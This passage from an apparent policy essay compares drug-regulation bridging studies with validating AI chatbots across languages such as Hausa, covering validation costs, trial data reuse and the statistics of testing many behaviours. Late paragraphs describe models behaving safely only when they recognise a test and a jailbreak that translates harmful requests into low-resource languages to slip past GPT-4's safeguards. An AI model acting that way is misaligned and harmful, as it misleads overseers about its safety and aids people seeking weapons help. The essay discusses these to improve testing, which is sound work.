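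Small sites are the main difficulty. A clinic that can have 20 answers checked each working day would need 125 working days to check 2,500, and by then the developer may have released a new version. Local validation can reveal common failures quickly, but for rare ones a small clinic must rely on evidence from elsewhere, and somebody must decide whether that evidence applies there. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* sensibly recommends matching the amount of validation to where a hospital will use a model and what its errors could do, instead of setting one minimum for every model.

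### Including the target population from the start

Developers can avoid some bridging by testing in every intended population before release. ICH similarly advises drug companies that studies for a drug meant for global sale include people representative of the regions where the company will seek approval. Vij and colleagues suggest that developers train and test with material written natively in the languages they support.

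This is the best approach for populations a developer already plans to serve. It lets the developer compare languages on the same version at the same time, and correct a problem in training instead of patching it later. But checking 2,500 answers in each of 50 languages, at $9 an answer, would cost over $1.1 million for one behaviour of one version. A leading developer could afford that, but a small Nigerian company probably couldn't.

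Local material can also have gaps. Lemofouet and colleagues left privacy violations and white-collar crime out of their Hausa dataset because they considered these topics specific to the West or not prominent locally. A chatbot tested only on that dataset could reveal private information in Hausa without anyone noticing.

### Objections to the comparison with drugs

When a few thousand checked answers can settle a question, testing is cheap enough that there is no need to extrapolate. The developer should test in Hausa and use the English results mainly to plan the test. Bridging is useful for rare harms and for outcomes in patients, which are harder to test directly. By the rule of three, showing that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 answers takes about 300,000 answers without that harm, which would cost about $2.7 million per language to check by hand. Studies of patient outcomes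 are also slow and expensive. Rare harms and patient outcomes are a much smaller part of AI testing than of drug testing.

Models, unlike drugs, also change after approval. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution for models that flag high-risk patients. Such a model affects patients only through what doctors do in response. If the old and new versions both flag a patient, doctors should respond the same way to both, so investigators can reuse that patient's result from the old trial. They need to recruit mainly patients whom only the new version flags.

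How much reusing data saves depends on how similar the versions are. An earlier breast cancer model had flagged 46.6% of the mammograms that a later model with the same purpose rated in the riskiest 5%. A third model, trained to assess breast density, had flagged only 2.5% of them. In a simulated series of screening trials, reusing data reduced recruitment by 46.6% and saved over $2.8 million.

The method requires that patients, outcomes, treatment and how closely doctors follow the model stay the same between trials, so it can carry results between versions of a model but not between populations. It is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because two versions rarely give identical answers. It might work for simple outputs, such as whether to send a patient to hospital, if users ignored the rest of the answer.

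The lack of an equivalent to pharmacology is a more serious weakness. Reynolds draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that the same observations can support incompatible predictions. A thousand safe English answers about malaria fit both the rule "this model answers malaria questions safely" and the rule "this model answers malaria questions safely in English". Chemists often know enough about a drug to choose between such rules, because they can identify the enzyme that breaks it down and measure how common the enzyme's variants are, but AI developers mostly can't do the equivalent.

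But pharmacologists also fail to predict many differences, as the Japanese survey of blood levels showed. ICH expected regulators to need fewer bridging studies as they gained experience, and AI developers could learn from experience too if they published their results by language and setting. Until they do, they should demonstrate low sensitivity for each kind of model rather than assume it, and test more often than a drug company would.

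A drug usually has a few approved uses, while a chatbot has thousands. Suppose a developer tests 20 behaviours in Hausa against a failure limit of 1%, and each has a true failure rate of 0.5%. With about 2,500 questions per behaviour, each has an 80% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that all 20 pass is 0.8^20, or about 1%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 5,000 questions per behaviour. The developer can reduce the work by testing the most sensitive behaviours first, but a certificate should list the behaviours tested and not describe the whole model as safe in Hausa.

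Unlike a drug, a model can also recognise that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness can distort a comparison between languages as well as a single result. Suppose a model fails in 2% of real conversations in both English and Hausa, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the English tests and 50% of the Hausa ones, its measured failure rates are 0.2% and 1%, and the developer will see a difference between the languages that doesn't exist in real use. A developer can't rule this out before release, so it should compare failure rates in testing and in use for each language.

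The comparison is weakest when users are adversaries. E5 counts likely misuse as a sign of sensitivity, but people who misuse a painkiller in one country don't make it more dangerous to patients in another. With a chatbot, someone in Ohio can translate a request for help with a weapon into Hausa and translate the answer back. Lemofouet and colleagues cite earlier research in which translating harmful requests into languages with little training data helped them get past GPT-4's safeguards. Weak safeguards in Hausa can therefore endanger people who don't speak it.

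Average failure rates are also a poor measure of the risk from someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. To test safeguards against deliberate misuse, a developer should have skilled attackers look for the language in which the safeguards are weakest, among those the model can write competently. The developer should then judge the safeguards by the results in that language, regardless of how many people speak it.
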